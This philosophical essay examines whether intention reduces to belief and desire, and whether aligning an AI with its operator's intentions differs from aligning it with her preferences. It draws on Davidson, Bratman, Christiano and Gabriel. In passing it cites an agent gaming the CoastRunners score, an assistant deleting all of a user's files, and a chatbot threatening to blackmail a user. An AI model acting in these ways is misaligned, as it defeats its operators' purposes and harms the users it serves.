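# Whether intention reduces to belief and desire, and whether intent alignment is only preference alignment

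## What are intention, desire and preference, and why does the difference matter for AI?

An intention is the state of intending to do something, whether now or next year. Philosophers of action disagree about what kind of state that is. Some think it consists of desires and beliefs. On this view, a person who intends to catch a train wants to catch it, or wants something that catching it will bring, and has suitable beliefs about how to catch it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave this view its modern form in 1963 and later moved away from it. Others, most influentially Michael Bratman in a 1987 book, think intention is a distinct state that commits a person to a course of action in a way that desire alone does not.

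The question has long mattered in ethics, where the doctrine of double effect distinguishes between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. It now matters for artificial intelligence too. On some definitions, an AI system is aligned when it tries to do what its operator, the person on whose behalf it acts, intends or wants it to do. Another common aim is for the system to satisfy the operator's preferences. It is hard to tell whether these aims are different without knowing how intentions, desires and preferences differ.

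Suppose an operator has a meeting in another city on Thursday. Two trains run on Wednesday, one in the morning and one in the evening, and they would suit her equally well. She tells her AI assistant to book the morning train.

### Three uses of "intention"

This case involves all three of the usual senses of "intention". The operator intends to travel on the morning train, which is an intention for the future that she can have before doing anything about it. She types her message with the intention of getting a ticket, which is her purpose in typing. She also types it intentionally, which would not be true if her sleeve had caught the keys. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* set the terms of the modern debate in the 1950s, thought it implausible that the word just has three different meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the field's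 principal task is to find what unites the three senses.

The argument over reduction is mainly about the first use. When an action is under way, we can describe it by citing what the person wants and how she thinks she will get it, and this may not leave anything out. When an intention is for the future, there is no action yet to describe. Someone may intend to write a book review before opening the book. This state also continues after the action starts, because nearly everything people do takes time. Halfway through her message, the operator still intends to write the second half, much as she intended to write the whole message before she began.

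What a person does intentionally is an unreliable guide to what she intends. In an example that goes back to Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. Many philosophers would say that he poisons the household intentionally, though he neither intends nor desires their deaths.

A minority of philosophers deny that intention is a mental state. On Michael Thompson's view, which develops Anscombe's, to intend to do something is already to be under way with doing it, even if only barely. English usage gives this some support, since people say "she is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before she has done anything to get there. But a person can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which takes no preparation, or intend not to be hit by a car on the way home, and it is hard to say what action is already under way.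 These cases are a difficulty for Thompson but do not refute him, because he can loosen the notion of being under way. The question of whether intention reduces to belief and desire arises only if intention is a mental state, as most philosophers think it is.

Intention is more complicated when someone else does the acting. The operator intends *to* travel, and she also intends *that* the assistant book her a seat. *Intentions in tension* (Tolvanen, 2019) surveys critics of reduction, including Myles Brand, who pointed out that "Richard desires that Pat vote" concerns one action, Pat's, whereas "Richard intends that Pat vote" concerns two, because Richard must do something to bring the vote about. Likewise, the operator's intention that the assistant book a seat concerns both her instruction and the assistant's booking.

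### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The standard way to tell beliefs from desires also comes from Anscombe. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up the same. Suppose both say "butter", but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing his record, but the shopper has to go back to the shop, because crossing out "butter" on his list wouldn't correct his.

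Beliefs, like the detective's record, have a mind-to-world direction of fit, meaning that the mind should match the world. Desires, like the shopping list, have a world-to-mind direction of fit, meaning that the world should match the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out two proposals for what the metaphor of fit literally means. One is that beliefs ought to conform to the world, while the world ought to conform to desires. The other is that the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to bring about what would satisfy them. The first sounds odd for spiteful desires, since the world surely has no duty to conform to them. No consensus is in sight, but the rough grouping of attitudes still holds.

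Intention has the same direction of fit as desire. If the operator intends to take the morning train and absent-mindedly boards the evening one, the error is in what she did. This similarity is part of what makes a reduction tempting, but it proves little, since hopes also have this direction of fit and nobody intends everything she hopes for. Intention also seems to involve belief. The British philosopher Paul Grice observed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not", and one explanation is that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. There are other explanations, but this apparent link helps explain why those who hope to build intentions out of simpler states use beliefs as well as desires.

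### Wanting to do what one would rather not do

Suppose the operator dreads Thursday's meeting and is going only because she promised. She has no appetite for going, so in ordinary talk she does not want to go, but she does have a desire to go in the sense that philosophers of action mostly use, which covers any attitude that inclines a person towards something. In a passage quoted in Marcus's *Wanting and Willing*, T. M. Scanlon counts a sense of duty, loyalty and pride as desires in this broad sense, alongside an interest in pleasure. Philippa Foot described the same usage as indicating "a motivational direction and nothing more".

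Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, gives an everyday example. Two friends each secretly crave the last slice of pizza. One says he couldn't eat another thing and lets the other have it. In the behavioural sense, he wants his friend to have the slice, since that is what he is disposed to bring about and he would not change his choice. But he is genuinely attracted to eating it himself. Heathwood argues that only this second kind of wanting bears on how well a person's life goes. An AI assistant instructed to get people what they want would give the slice to one friend or the other depending on which kind of wanting its designers meant.

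Philosophers of intention largely agree that anyone who intends to do something wants to do it, in the broad sense of "want". Brand disagreed, arguing that people can act from duty or under coercion without wanting to do what they do. Tolvanen replies that the desire to do the act can derive from the desire to do one's duty, just as the desire to go to the station derives from the desire to catch the train. That seems right, and it answers at least the objection about duty.

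Scanlon pointed out that if anything that moves a person to act counts as a desire, then it is true by definition that only desires move people to act. Similarly, Davidson's term "pro-attitude" covers every favourable attitude towards an action, and if "desire" means no more than that, intentions are desires by definition and the reduction is uninteresting. An interesting reduction needs a notion of desire that is broad enough to include duty and can be explained without mentioning intention. One candidate is the most widely held theory of desire, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. A person can have many such dispositions at once, some of them incompatible, and act on only a few.

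### From desires to preferences and utilities

A desire has one object and a preference has two. To say that the operator wants to take the morning train is to say nothing about the evening train, whereas to say that she prefers the morning train is to compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) builds the standard notation on a single relation, *A* ≽ *B*, which means that the person ranks *A* at least as high as *B*. Two others follow from it:

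- She strictly prefers *A* to *B*, written *A* ≻ *B*, when *A* ≽ *B* and it is not the case that *B* ≽ *A*.
- She is indifferent between them, written *A* ~ *B*, when *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *A*.

When the operator sits down to write, she ranks the morning train (*M*) and the evening train (*E*) equally, written *M* ~ *E*. She may still desire to take each train, so a person can have desires without a preference between them. Preference doesn't require desire either, since she may prefer a filling to an extraction while wanting neither.

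Preferences can be partial or total. The operator might prefer the evening train for the sake of sleep, and the morning train for the sake of an unhurried dinner on arrival. Her total preference takes into account everything she considers relevant, and in this sense she is indifferent between the two trains. Indifference differs from having no ranking. A person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda without ranking them equally, in which case her preferences are incomplete.

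A utility function represents a ranking by assigning each option a number *u*, so that *A* ≻ *B* exactly when *u*(*A*) > *u*(*B*), and options between which the person is indifferent get the same number. Only preferences that are complete and transitive (if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*) can be represented this way. Where only the order matters, the sizes of the numbers have no meaning, so assigning 5 to each train and 2 to staying at home represents the same preferences as assigning 500 and 3.

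Decision theorists give the sizes of utilities a meaning by looking at preferences between gambles. Suppose staying at home has utility 0, either train has utility 1, and the operator is indifferent between a certain seat on a slow coach and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a train and a 40 per cent chance of staying at home. The coach then has utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. These numbers encode her ranking, not pleasure or any other good she is pursuing, and the trains have equal numbers because she ranks them equal. The notation does not show whether settling on the morning train changes that ranking.

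### What it would be to reduce intention

"Intention reduces to belief and desire" can be a claim about what a word means or about what mental states there are. The first claim is that "to intend something" means to have certain beliefs and desires. This definition has to hold for every creature that could intend anything, so a single coherent counterexample refutes it, however fanciful. The second claim is that a full list of a person's beliefs and desires, and of how they are connected, already includes her intentions.

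Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the second claim but not the first. He argues that a suitably related desire and belief are sufficient for an intention, and that human intentions are made up in this way. He concedes that other minds might be different, and that people could build artificial intelligences whose intentions do not consist of beliefs and desires. This concession protects his view from counterexamples about imaginary creatures, but not from those drawn from ordinary human deliberation. His view still bears on AI alignment, because the intention an assistant should serve is its human operator's, which consists of beliefs and desires if human intentions do.

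Intention reduces to belief and desire only if intentions consist of beliefs and desires. Finding beliefs and desires wherever there is an intention isn't enough to establish this, because most opponents of reduction expect to find them there too. Showing that beliefs and desires cause intentions isn't enough either, because an intention could outlast its causes but not the states it consists of. Suppose that by Tuesday the operator has forgotten why she wanted to make the trip but is still set on catching the morning train. An opponent of reduction can say that her intention has outlasted the desire that led to it. A reductionist has to find a desire she still has that is part of the intention, perhaps a desire to stick to her plans.

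The reduction can be denied in a weaker or a stronger form, a distinction Tolvanen takes from the philosopher Michael Ridge. The weak denial is that intentions do not consist *wholly* of beliefs and desires. A desire could still be one ingredient, alongside something else, such as a commitment to act. The strong denial is that intentions do not consist of beliefs and desires *even in part*. This is consistent with the agreed point that whoever intends to do something wants to do it, because one thing can entail another without being partly made of it. For example, being a widow entails having been married, but the marriage is not a part of the widow.

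There are also intermediate positions. Someone could hold that intentions for the future are irreducible but intentions in present action are not, although Tolvanen knows of nobody who does. To refute reductionism, a critic needs only one human intention that cannot be reduced, because the reductionist must account for all of them. In practice, critics go further and claim that irreducible intentions are common and that people could not behave as they do without them.

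### The collapse claim

Intent alignment is the aim that an AI system try to do what its operator intends or wants it to do. Preference alignment is the aim that it act in ways that satisfy the operator's preferences. The collapse claim is that these are the same aim. If the assistant books the evening train because the operator ranked the two trains equally, the claim implies that it has either met both aims or missed both.

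Intention could reduce to belief and desire without intent alignment being only preference alignment, and the reverse is also possible. Intentions might consist of beliefs and desires and still not be preferences, since a belief doesn't rank anything and a desire need not compare its object with anything else. Or intentions might be distinct mental states, while every operator also prefers, all things considered, that her assistant carry out her intentions. An assistant that satisfied her preferences would then also do what she intended.

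## What does "what the operator wants" mean in definitions of intent alignment?

The best-known definition of intent alignment comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed in 2018 that an AI system *A* is aligned with an operator *H* when *A* is trying to do what *H* wants it to do. He compared such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as he can to do what his employer wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or know too little about his employer's preferences to see that the side effect is bad. On Christiano's view, these mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned, because alignment concerns the assistant's motives and not his knowledge or ability.

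In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property "intent alignment". The intent in question is the AI system's, since the definition concerns what the system is trying to do. The definition mentions what the operator wants but not what she intends. The name is therefore no evidence that the target is her intentions rather than her preferences. If anything, Christiano's own remarks suggest that the target is her preferences. He had earlier used "the alignment problem" for the problem of building systems that share human preferences or values, and he described alignment in the new sense as a way to stop an AI system's preferences from diverging from its operator's.

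A phrase like "trying to do what she wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de dicto* ("about what is said") and *de re* ("about the thing"). In Christiano's example, an assistant believes its operator likes apples and goes out to buy some, but she prefers oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, the phrase gives the content of the assistant's aim, which is to do what she wants even while it buys the wrong fruit. On the *de re* reading, the phrase is about the particular thing the assistant is trying to do, which is to buy apples. She doesn't want that, so the description is false. Christiano meant his definition *de dicto*. He thought the *de re* reading was defensible, but it would have brought in many problems that he considered less urgent.

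The meaning of "wants" matters more on the *de dicto* reading, because the operator's wants are then part of the system's aim. An assistant that aims to do what its operator has decided on has a different aim from one that aims to do what is best for her, even if the designers of both would say that their assistant is trying to do what she wants. Christiano called "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

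In reply to Christiano's proposal, Wei Dai imagined an operator who is wrong about her own values and so wants something harmful. A system that tries to do what she wants seems to be aligned by Christiano's definition, but it is not aligned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, which requires a system to reliably pursue beneficial goals. Christiano answered that by "wants" he meant "some hard-to-define idealization", and he thought that everyday English also idealizes a little. For example, if someone tries to get me what I want but misses a consideration that would completely change my mind, we would normally say he made a mistake.

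Dai seems right that most people understand "want" as what a person currently thinks she wants, and that they would keep misunderstanding the definition. Christiano's observation about mistakes also supports less than he needed it to. The helper's mistake may be that he didn't tell me about the consideration, and telling me is different from acting on the choice I would have made had I known.

Another participant, Rohin Shah, liked the definition because it separates giving a system the right motivation from making it competent enough to succeed. Dai worried that this split treats helping people understand their own values as a matter of competence, where it may look less important. The worry is fair if "wants" means what the operator would want on reflection, since working that out could be harder than anything else the assistant has to do.

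### Four readings and one request

Suppose the operator of the earlier example tells her assistant on Sunday to book the Wednesday morning train as soon as tickets go on sale on Tuesday night. By then she has a fever. What she would most like is to sleep late on Wednesday, though she has not changed her plan. Her hosts have meanwhile moved Thursday's meeting online, and she hasn't heard. She would do better to rest for the whole week, but she knows that and would attend the meeting anyway. The same request now leads to four different actions, depending on what "wants" means:

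- If it means what she has decided on, the assistant should book the morning train.
- If it means what she desires most at the moment, the assistant should book the evening train, so that she can sleep.
- If it means what she would prefer if informed, the assistant should buy no ticket and send her the link to the online meeting.
- If it means what is good for her, the assistant should send her apologies and let her rest.

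The assistant should obviously tell her about the meeting. Christiano expected an aligned system to ask questions when the decision was important enough, the system was unsure enough, and the interruption would not annoy her too much. Once she knows, she will probably decide against the trip, and the first and third readings will give the same answer. They give different answers when the assistant can't reach her before the tickets sell out.

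Even the first reading is ambiguous when the operator's decisions conflict. For example, she may have decided to take the morning train and to attend a meeting, but the train no longer helps her get there. An assistant that serves her decisions has to know which one she made for the sake of the other.

The second reading relies on the narrow sense of "desire", in which desiring something means finding it attractive. In the broad sense, which includes a sense of duty, a reductionist may say that her strongest desire is still to take the morning train, because otherwise she would no longer intend to take it. The dispute over reduction is partly about whether the first two readings can also differ in the broad sense.

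All four readings share a further ambiguity, since "what the operator wants" could mean everything she wants or only what she wants the assistant to do. She may want a promotion without wanting her assistant to lobby her boss for it. Christiano's phrase "wants it to do" covers only the assistant's conduct. A system that tried to achieve all her goals, whether or not she wanted its help with them, would have a different aim.

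### Gabriel's list of targets

The philosopher Iason Gabriel separated most of these readings in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He noticed that writers had described apparently similar aims in different terms. In 1960 Norbert Wiener wanted a machine's purpose to be the one "we really desire". The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 referred to human values, and in 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues asked how to create agents that follow the user's intentions. Gabriel distinguished six possible targets for alignment and found a problem with each.

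| Target | What the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I instruct it to do | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose |
| Expressed intentions | What I intend it to do | I may have no clear intention, or a misinformed or harmful one |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour reveals I prefer | I may choose what harms me or others |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | Information does not rule out harmful aims |
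| Interests | What is objectively best for me | What is best for me may wrong someone else |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

The case for separating instructions from intentions is the clearest. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. Gabriel's modern equivalent is an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In both cases, the outcome matched what people had specified but not what they intended.

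Gabriel had two kinds of reason for not stopping at intentions. The first is moral. A person can intend something foolish or cruel, and a system that understood her perfectly would then help her do it. This is a reason to limit what an assistant does for its operator, but it doesn't show that her intentions differ from her preferences, because preferences can be just as foolish or cruel. The second is that people don't have intentions about every choice. Gabriel cited Bratman's view that intentions belong to plans that are usually partial and that people fill in later. A fast-moving AI system may reach a choice about which its operator has no intention yet. For example, she may intend to get a seat on the morning train but have no intention about whether it is by the window. She may well prefer the window, though, and then her preferences can guide the assistant.

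An advantage of revealed preferences is that a system can observe behaviour all the time, even when no one is giving it instructions. Gabriel's objections to them are again partly moral. People sometimes choose things because they are addicted or want others to suffer, and those who have had little all their lives may learn to want little. He also raised the technical problem that any observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called "degeneracy". For example, an operator who takes the morning train may have preferred it, or she may have ranked the trains equally and picked one, and her behaviour is the same either way.

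The list is imperfect evidence that intention and preference are separate targets. Gabriel's second item is *expressed* intentions and his third is *revealed* preferences, so the two differ in the source of the evidence as well as in the attitude. People also express preferences, and their behaviour often reveals what they intend. Someone who accepts the collapse claim could say that the assistant's only target is the operator's preferences, which it learns about from what she says and does. Gabriel's point about partial plans is harder to explain this way, since it would hold even if the assistant could read her mind.

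He concluded that a system should follow principles that draw on several of the six. These principles would let the operator direct the system within limits that protect other people.

### How training blurred the difference

The paper in which OpenAI introduced its InstructGPT models in 2022 gave the alignment of language models with user intent as its aim. The researchers understood intent broadly. It covered explicit intentions, such as having the model follow an instruction, and implicit ones, such as having it be truthful. What they trained on, however, was comparisons. Hired labellers read a prompt and ranked several possible responses from best to worst. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to give each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*) that predicted these rankings. In this kind of model the probability that a labeller prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂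 depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*y*₁ ≻ *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if the first is higher by 1, it is about 73 per cent. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce responses with high scores.

The score works much like a utility function, so it is partly right to say that the researchers aimed at intent and captured preference. The labellers did rank the responses, but the researchers had asked them to work out what the person who wrote the prompt intended. A labeller who ranks one summary above another may be reporting that it is closer to what the user asked for, regardless of which she would enjoy reading more. Her ranking then expresses a belief about someone else's intention in the form of a preference. The paper acknowledged that the labellers could get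 this wrong, since they had not written most of the prompts themselves.

A ranking can carry information about intentions, so training on comparisons does not establish the collapse claim. It does explain why the two aims became hard to tell apart in practice, because the finished data can't be used to tell whether a response won because it fitted the user's intention or because the labeller liked it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which repeats Gabriel's list, observes that efforts to align AI systems rely heavily on preferences in practice, for instance by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. It also describes an emerging consensus that this is not enough, because someone can click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to.

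### What developers now ask of their systems

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, requires an assistant to respect both the "explicit wording and underlying intent" of instructions. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI classes this as a case of misaligned goals, and wants the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask when necessary. This wording is from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe later changes, up to 18 August 2026, which mainly concern teenage users and false premises in users' questions.

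The first reading of "wants", what the operator has decided on, fits most of these rules best. When a user gives an instruction that contradicts her previous one, the later instruction replaces the earlier. A new decision replaces an old one in the same way, whereas a new desire normally joins the old ones and competes with them. Since September 2025 OpenAI has also required agents to keep to a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including which actions and costs she allows. Under this rule, an assistant that is sure she would be happy with a more expensive ticket still needs her agreement, explicit or implicit.

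Preferences matter when the operator has not made a decision. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's default rules as the assistant's best guess at what to do when nobody has specified a preference. It says such rules are needed in practice because an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. OpenAI also rejects a version of the fourth reading, at least on the scale of society. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. A user's instructions still rank below those of the developer whose product she is using, and both rank below OpenAI's own rules.

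Anthropic mixes the readings more freely. The preface to *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) presents the document as a description of Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models. On helping people, the document distinguishes a person's immediate desires, the specific outcomes she wants from an interaction, from her final goals, the deeper motives behind the request. In the train example, the ticket is an immediate desire and attending the meeting is a final goal. Anthropic's summary of the document adds that Claude should act out of genuine care while treating users as intelligent adults "capable of deciding what is good for them". What is good for the user therefore matters, but she decides what that is.

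Recent general definitions of alignment use "intend" rather than "want", and don't always specify whose intentions they mean. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a common definition requires an AI system's goals, values and behaviour to be those that its creators or operators intended. Since scientists know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if any, much research uses the shorter definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a system as misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Its example is a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, which it calls misaligned because nobody intended such outputs. But an output that nobody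 intended, such as a good joke from a chatbot, need not conflict with anyone's intentions. The threats were a problem because they conflicted with what developers and users intended, or at least with what they wanted.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) uses "want" and "intend" almost interchangeably. Under one concept of alignment it identifies, a system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and the paper then explains that target by reference to the developers' intentions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more careful. It notes that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. With so many meanings available, it is easy to decide after the fact that nobody intended a bad result. The paper proposes fixing the target in advance. This helps,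 but it doesn't by itself exclude the informed reading, because one can specify in advance that the assistant should do whatever the operator would endorse if informed and still have to find out what that is.

### Can an operator intend what her assistant does?

Definitions that use "intend" face an objection that those using "want" do not. People can want nearly anything, perhaps even things they know to be impossible, but many philosophers, including Annette Baier and John Searle, have held that a person can intend only her own actions. If this "own action condition" is correct, the operator cannot strictly intend the assistant's booking, and an assistant told to do what she intends seems to have nothing to do.

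Defenders of the condition read sentences that appear to violate it, such as "she intends that the assistant book a seat", as short for sentences like "she intends to do what it takes to get the assistant to book a seat". Kirk Ludwig argued for this kind of translation in 2016. The conference paper *I intend that we J* (2020) raises doubts about his argument and offers apparent counterexamples, in which someone intends that a group do something together without intending to do anything she thinks of as contributing to it.

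Bruce Vermazen and Wayne Davis had already defended the view that one can intend that something happen. The fullest argument is in Ferrero's *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?* (2013), which begins with a simpler attitude he calls aiming. To aim at a state of affairs is to be set on bringing it about and able to adjust when something gets in the way. Ferrero separates what a person aims at from what it takes for her to succeed. Suppose the operator is aiming at having a seat on the train, and the railway gives her one through a clerical error before she has done anything. Her desire for a seat is satisfied, but she has not achieved her aim, because the seat did not come about through her efforts. Success therefore requires her own agency, even though she was aiming at a seat and not at exercising that agency.

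Ferrero argues that pursuing a goal always begins with the person who has it, but that the goal can be a long way off and can include what other people do. The person may even reach it without intervening. In Harry Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill is ready to steer or brake but may never have to. An operator is in much the same position when she watches her assistant fill in a booking form, ready to stop it if it picks the wrong date.

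Intentions must meet stricter requirements than aims. They should be fairly stable, and they are subject to agglomeration, which requires that it be rational to intend together the things one intends separately. Ferrero argues that these differences don't support the own action condition, and the train example backs up his argument. If the operator intends that her assistant book her on the morning train, and also intends to be at the dentist's that morning, she has the same conflict to resolve as if she were booking the ticket herself.

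A stricter requirement is that a person can intend only what she believes her intention settles. *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends* rejects this "settle condition" too, along with the own action condition and a requirement of control. It argues that having an intention consists in having a certain cluster of dispositions, and that people can intend social ends they neither control nor settle because they can have those dispositions towards them. A defender of the settle condition will reply that the cluster must include a disposition to treat the matter as closed, and that someone who lacks it is only aiming or hoping. For an operator, the answer depends on how reliable her assistant is. If she can count on it to book what she asks for, her decision settles the matter and she can plan around the booking. If it often books something else, she has to check what it does, and it is less clear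 that she intends the booking rather than hoping for it.

Definitions of alignment can work whether or not the own action condition is true. If it is true, "what the operator intends the assistant to do" can mean what she intends to bring about through the assistant. This would still differ in one way from "what she wants the assistant to do". Suppose she would love her assistant to answer an awkward email from her brother but hasn't decided whether to let it. An assistant that acted on what she wants would have a reason to reply, whereas one that acted on what she intends would wait for her to decide.

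## Did Davidson reduce intention to belief and desire?

An operator who would love her assistant to answer an awkward email, and hasn't decided whether to let it, has a desire but no intention. This description assumes that an intention is a state a person can be in. Donald Davidson denied this assumption in 1963 and accepted it in 1978. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) recalls that he had expected intending to be simple to explain once he understood acting with an intention. Instead, he found it the hardest of the three uses of "intention" to explain, and came to think that the other two depend on it. Philosophers still cite him as the model for reducing intention to belief and desire, so it matters which of his views they mean.

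### Acting with an intention

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action. He was responding to philosophers, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, who held that reasons explain actions without causing them. On his account, a reason consists of a pro-attitude towards actions with a certain feature and a belief that the action has that feature.

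Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's desire for light and his belief about the switch explain why he flipped it, but they don't explain why he alerted a prowler. He therefore flipped the switch intentionally but alerted the prowler unintentionally, although these are the same action.

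The account needs its causal part because people can have reasons they don't act on. James may want to please his mother, know that going to church will please her, and go to church only because he hopes to meet a friend there. For James to go with the intention of pleasing his mother, his desire to please her and his belief about how to do it must cause him to go.

In 1963 Davidson described the phrase "the intention of pleasing his mother" as "syncategorematic", meaning that it contributes to the sense of a whole sentence without standing for anything by itself. On his view, the phrase describes James's churchgoing more fully, in terms of the reason that caused it. Davidson said that acting with an intention requires beliefs, desires and actions, and that there is no further thing called an intention. So even in 1963 he did not say that an intention is a belief plus a desire.

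Davidson later recognised that a movement is intentional only if the belief and desire cause it in the right way. In his 1973 example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is. For this reason, his 1978 essay "Intending" describes the reduction of acting with an intention as "not definitional but ontological". The reduction does not translate talk of intentions into talk of beliefs and desires. If it succeeds, it shows only that people can act with intentions in a world that contains no special acts or states of will.

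### The man who never starts

Someone may intend to build a squirrel house without ever buying the wood, drawing a plan or doing anything else about it. "Intending" begins with this case, which Davidson calls pure intending. Davidson's 1963 account explains talk of intentions as a way of describing actions, so it doesn't apply when there is no action to describe. The person still intends to build the squirrel house, and that intention is presumably a state they are in.

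Davidson argued that the problem of pure intending also made his original account of acting with an intention incomplete. Someone who has begun an action still intends to do the rest of it, so if pure intending is a state, there is no reason to deny that people are in the same state when they carry out what they intend.

### Not speech, belief or desire

Davidson then tried to identify intending with something familiar. He allowed that coming to have an intention might count as something a person does, but this explains little because it doesn't tell us what state the person ends up in.

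A more informative proposal is that people form intentions by saying something, if only to themselves, as they make promises by saying "I promise". Davidson replied that promises depend on specific public conventions, and that there are none for forming intentions. Someone who breaks a promise also owes another person an explanation or an apology, while the man normally owes himself neither if he gives up on his squirrel house because he has changed his mind. An intention also differs from a command to oneself, because a person can disobey a command only while it is in force, and once the man changes his mind he no longer has an intention to disobey.

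The next candidate is the belief that one will do the thing. One reason to accept it is Grice's observation that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd. Davidson thought the oddness came from the act of saying it. A speaker who tells someone he intends to come normally entitles her to think he believes he will, but it doesn't follow that everyone who intends to come believes he will.

Davidson's counterexample is a man who writes heavily on a page, intending to produce ten legible carbon copies. He isn't confident that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is producing the copies intentionally. Davidson admitted that this action is already under way, but he found it hard to imagine that the point doesn't also apply to future actions. If the man can doubt that he is doing what he intends, he can surely doubt that he will do what he intends.

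Grice would say that such a person hasn't stated his intention accurately. In his example, a man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by Tuesday evening. Grice thought the man should have said that he intends to go if he is not in prison. But the man also won't go if he is ill or changes his mind, and the list of possible obstacles has no end. If he adds "if nothing prevents me", he tells us almost nothing. Davidson did accept some conditional intentions, such as an intention to leave a party early if the music is too loud. Loud music would be a reason for leaving, but being able to leave is not.

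Davidson's best argument against identifying intention with belief is that reasons for intending to do something differ from evidence that one will do it. A sailor sees a squall coming, doesn't want to capsize, and knows that reefing the mainsail (reducing its area) will keep the boat upright. These are her reasons for intending to reef, but they are not evidence that she will. To predict that she will reef, she would have to add facts about herself, such as that she has noticed the squall and wants to stay afloat. This seems decisive against the claim that her intention is an ordinary belief about what she will do. It doesn't show that she could have the intention without the belief, so Davidson also needed the carbon-copy example.

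Wanting is the most promising candidate, since people's reasons for intending to do something are much like their reasons for doing it. Davidson agreed that people want to do whatever they intend, in a very broad sense of "want". But he wanted to go to London the following week and didn't intend to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wanted more. This shows that a desire need not be an intention, but an intention might still be a desire that outweighs competing ones. To rule that out, Davidson distinguished the judgements that express desires from those that express intentions.

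### The poisoned sweet

Davidson thought that value judgements are the natural way to put desires into words, though he didn't think people make such a judgement whenever they want something. Suppose a man wants to eat something sweet. We might express his desire as "any action of eating something sweet is desirable". He also wants to avoid poison, so we would have to add "any action of eating something poisonous is undesirable". If someone then offered him a poisoned sweet, he would be committed to the view that eating it is both desirable and undesirable, even though there is nothing inconsistent about liking sweets and fearing poison.

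Davidson concluded that desires correspond to *prima facie* judgements that an action is desirable in so far as it has some feature. Someone can judge that eating a poisonous sweet is desirable in so far as the sweet tastes good and undesirable in so far as it is poisonous, without contradiction. But it would not be reasonable to do something merely because it has one attractive feature. Someone who eats the sweet has taken its attractions to be enough to act on, and his action corresponds to an *all-out*, or unconditional, judgement that eating it is desirable. Davidson proposed that a pure intention is an all-out judgement about a future action of one's own.

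An obvious difficulty with the proposal is that when the man intends to eat a sweet tomorrow, there is no particular action yet for him to judge. He can only judge actions of a certain kind, and it would be mad to approve of eating any sweet at all. Davidson answered that the man judges such actions desirable given the rest of what he believes about the future. He doesn't believe he will come across a poisoned sweet, so he isn't approving of eating one.

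This belief is an assumption without which he would not have the intention, but it is not part of what he intends. He intends to eat a sweet, not to eat one provided that nobody has poisoned it. Similarly, someone who intends to have a hearty breakfast tomorrow assumes that she will be hungry. Saying only that she intends to have one if she is hungry would leave out that she expects to be.

These beliefs help explain why "I intend to do it, but perhaps I won't" sounds strange, even though a person can intend to do something without believing that she will succeed. The speaker's intention depends on a view of the future that the second half of the sentence puts in doubt. It also follows that nobody can intend what she believes to be impossible, because no such action is consistent with her beliefs.

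Davidson compared an intention of this kind to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given what one now believes. It need not resemble a resolve or a commitment, and if the beliefs prove wrong, there is generally no reason to act on it.

### What is left of the reduction

Davidson's remark about an ontological reduction comes early in "Intending" and describes the account that the rest of the essay revises. By the end, he has added the all-out judgement to his analyses of both intentional action and intending.

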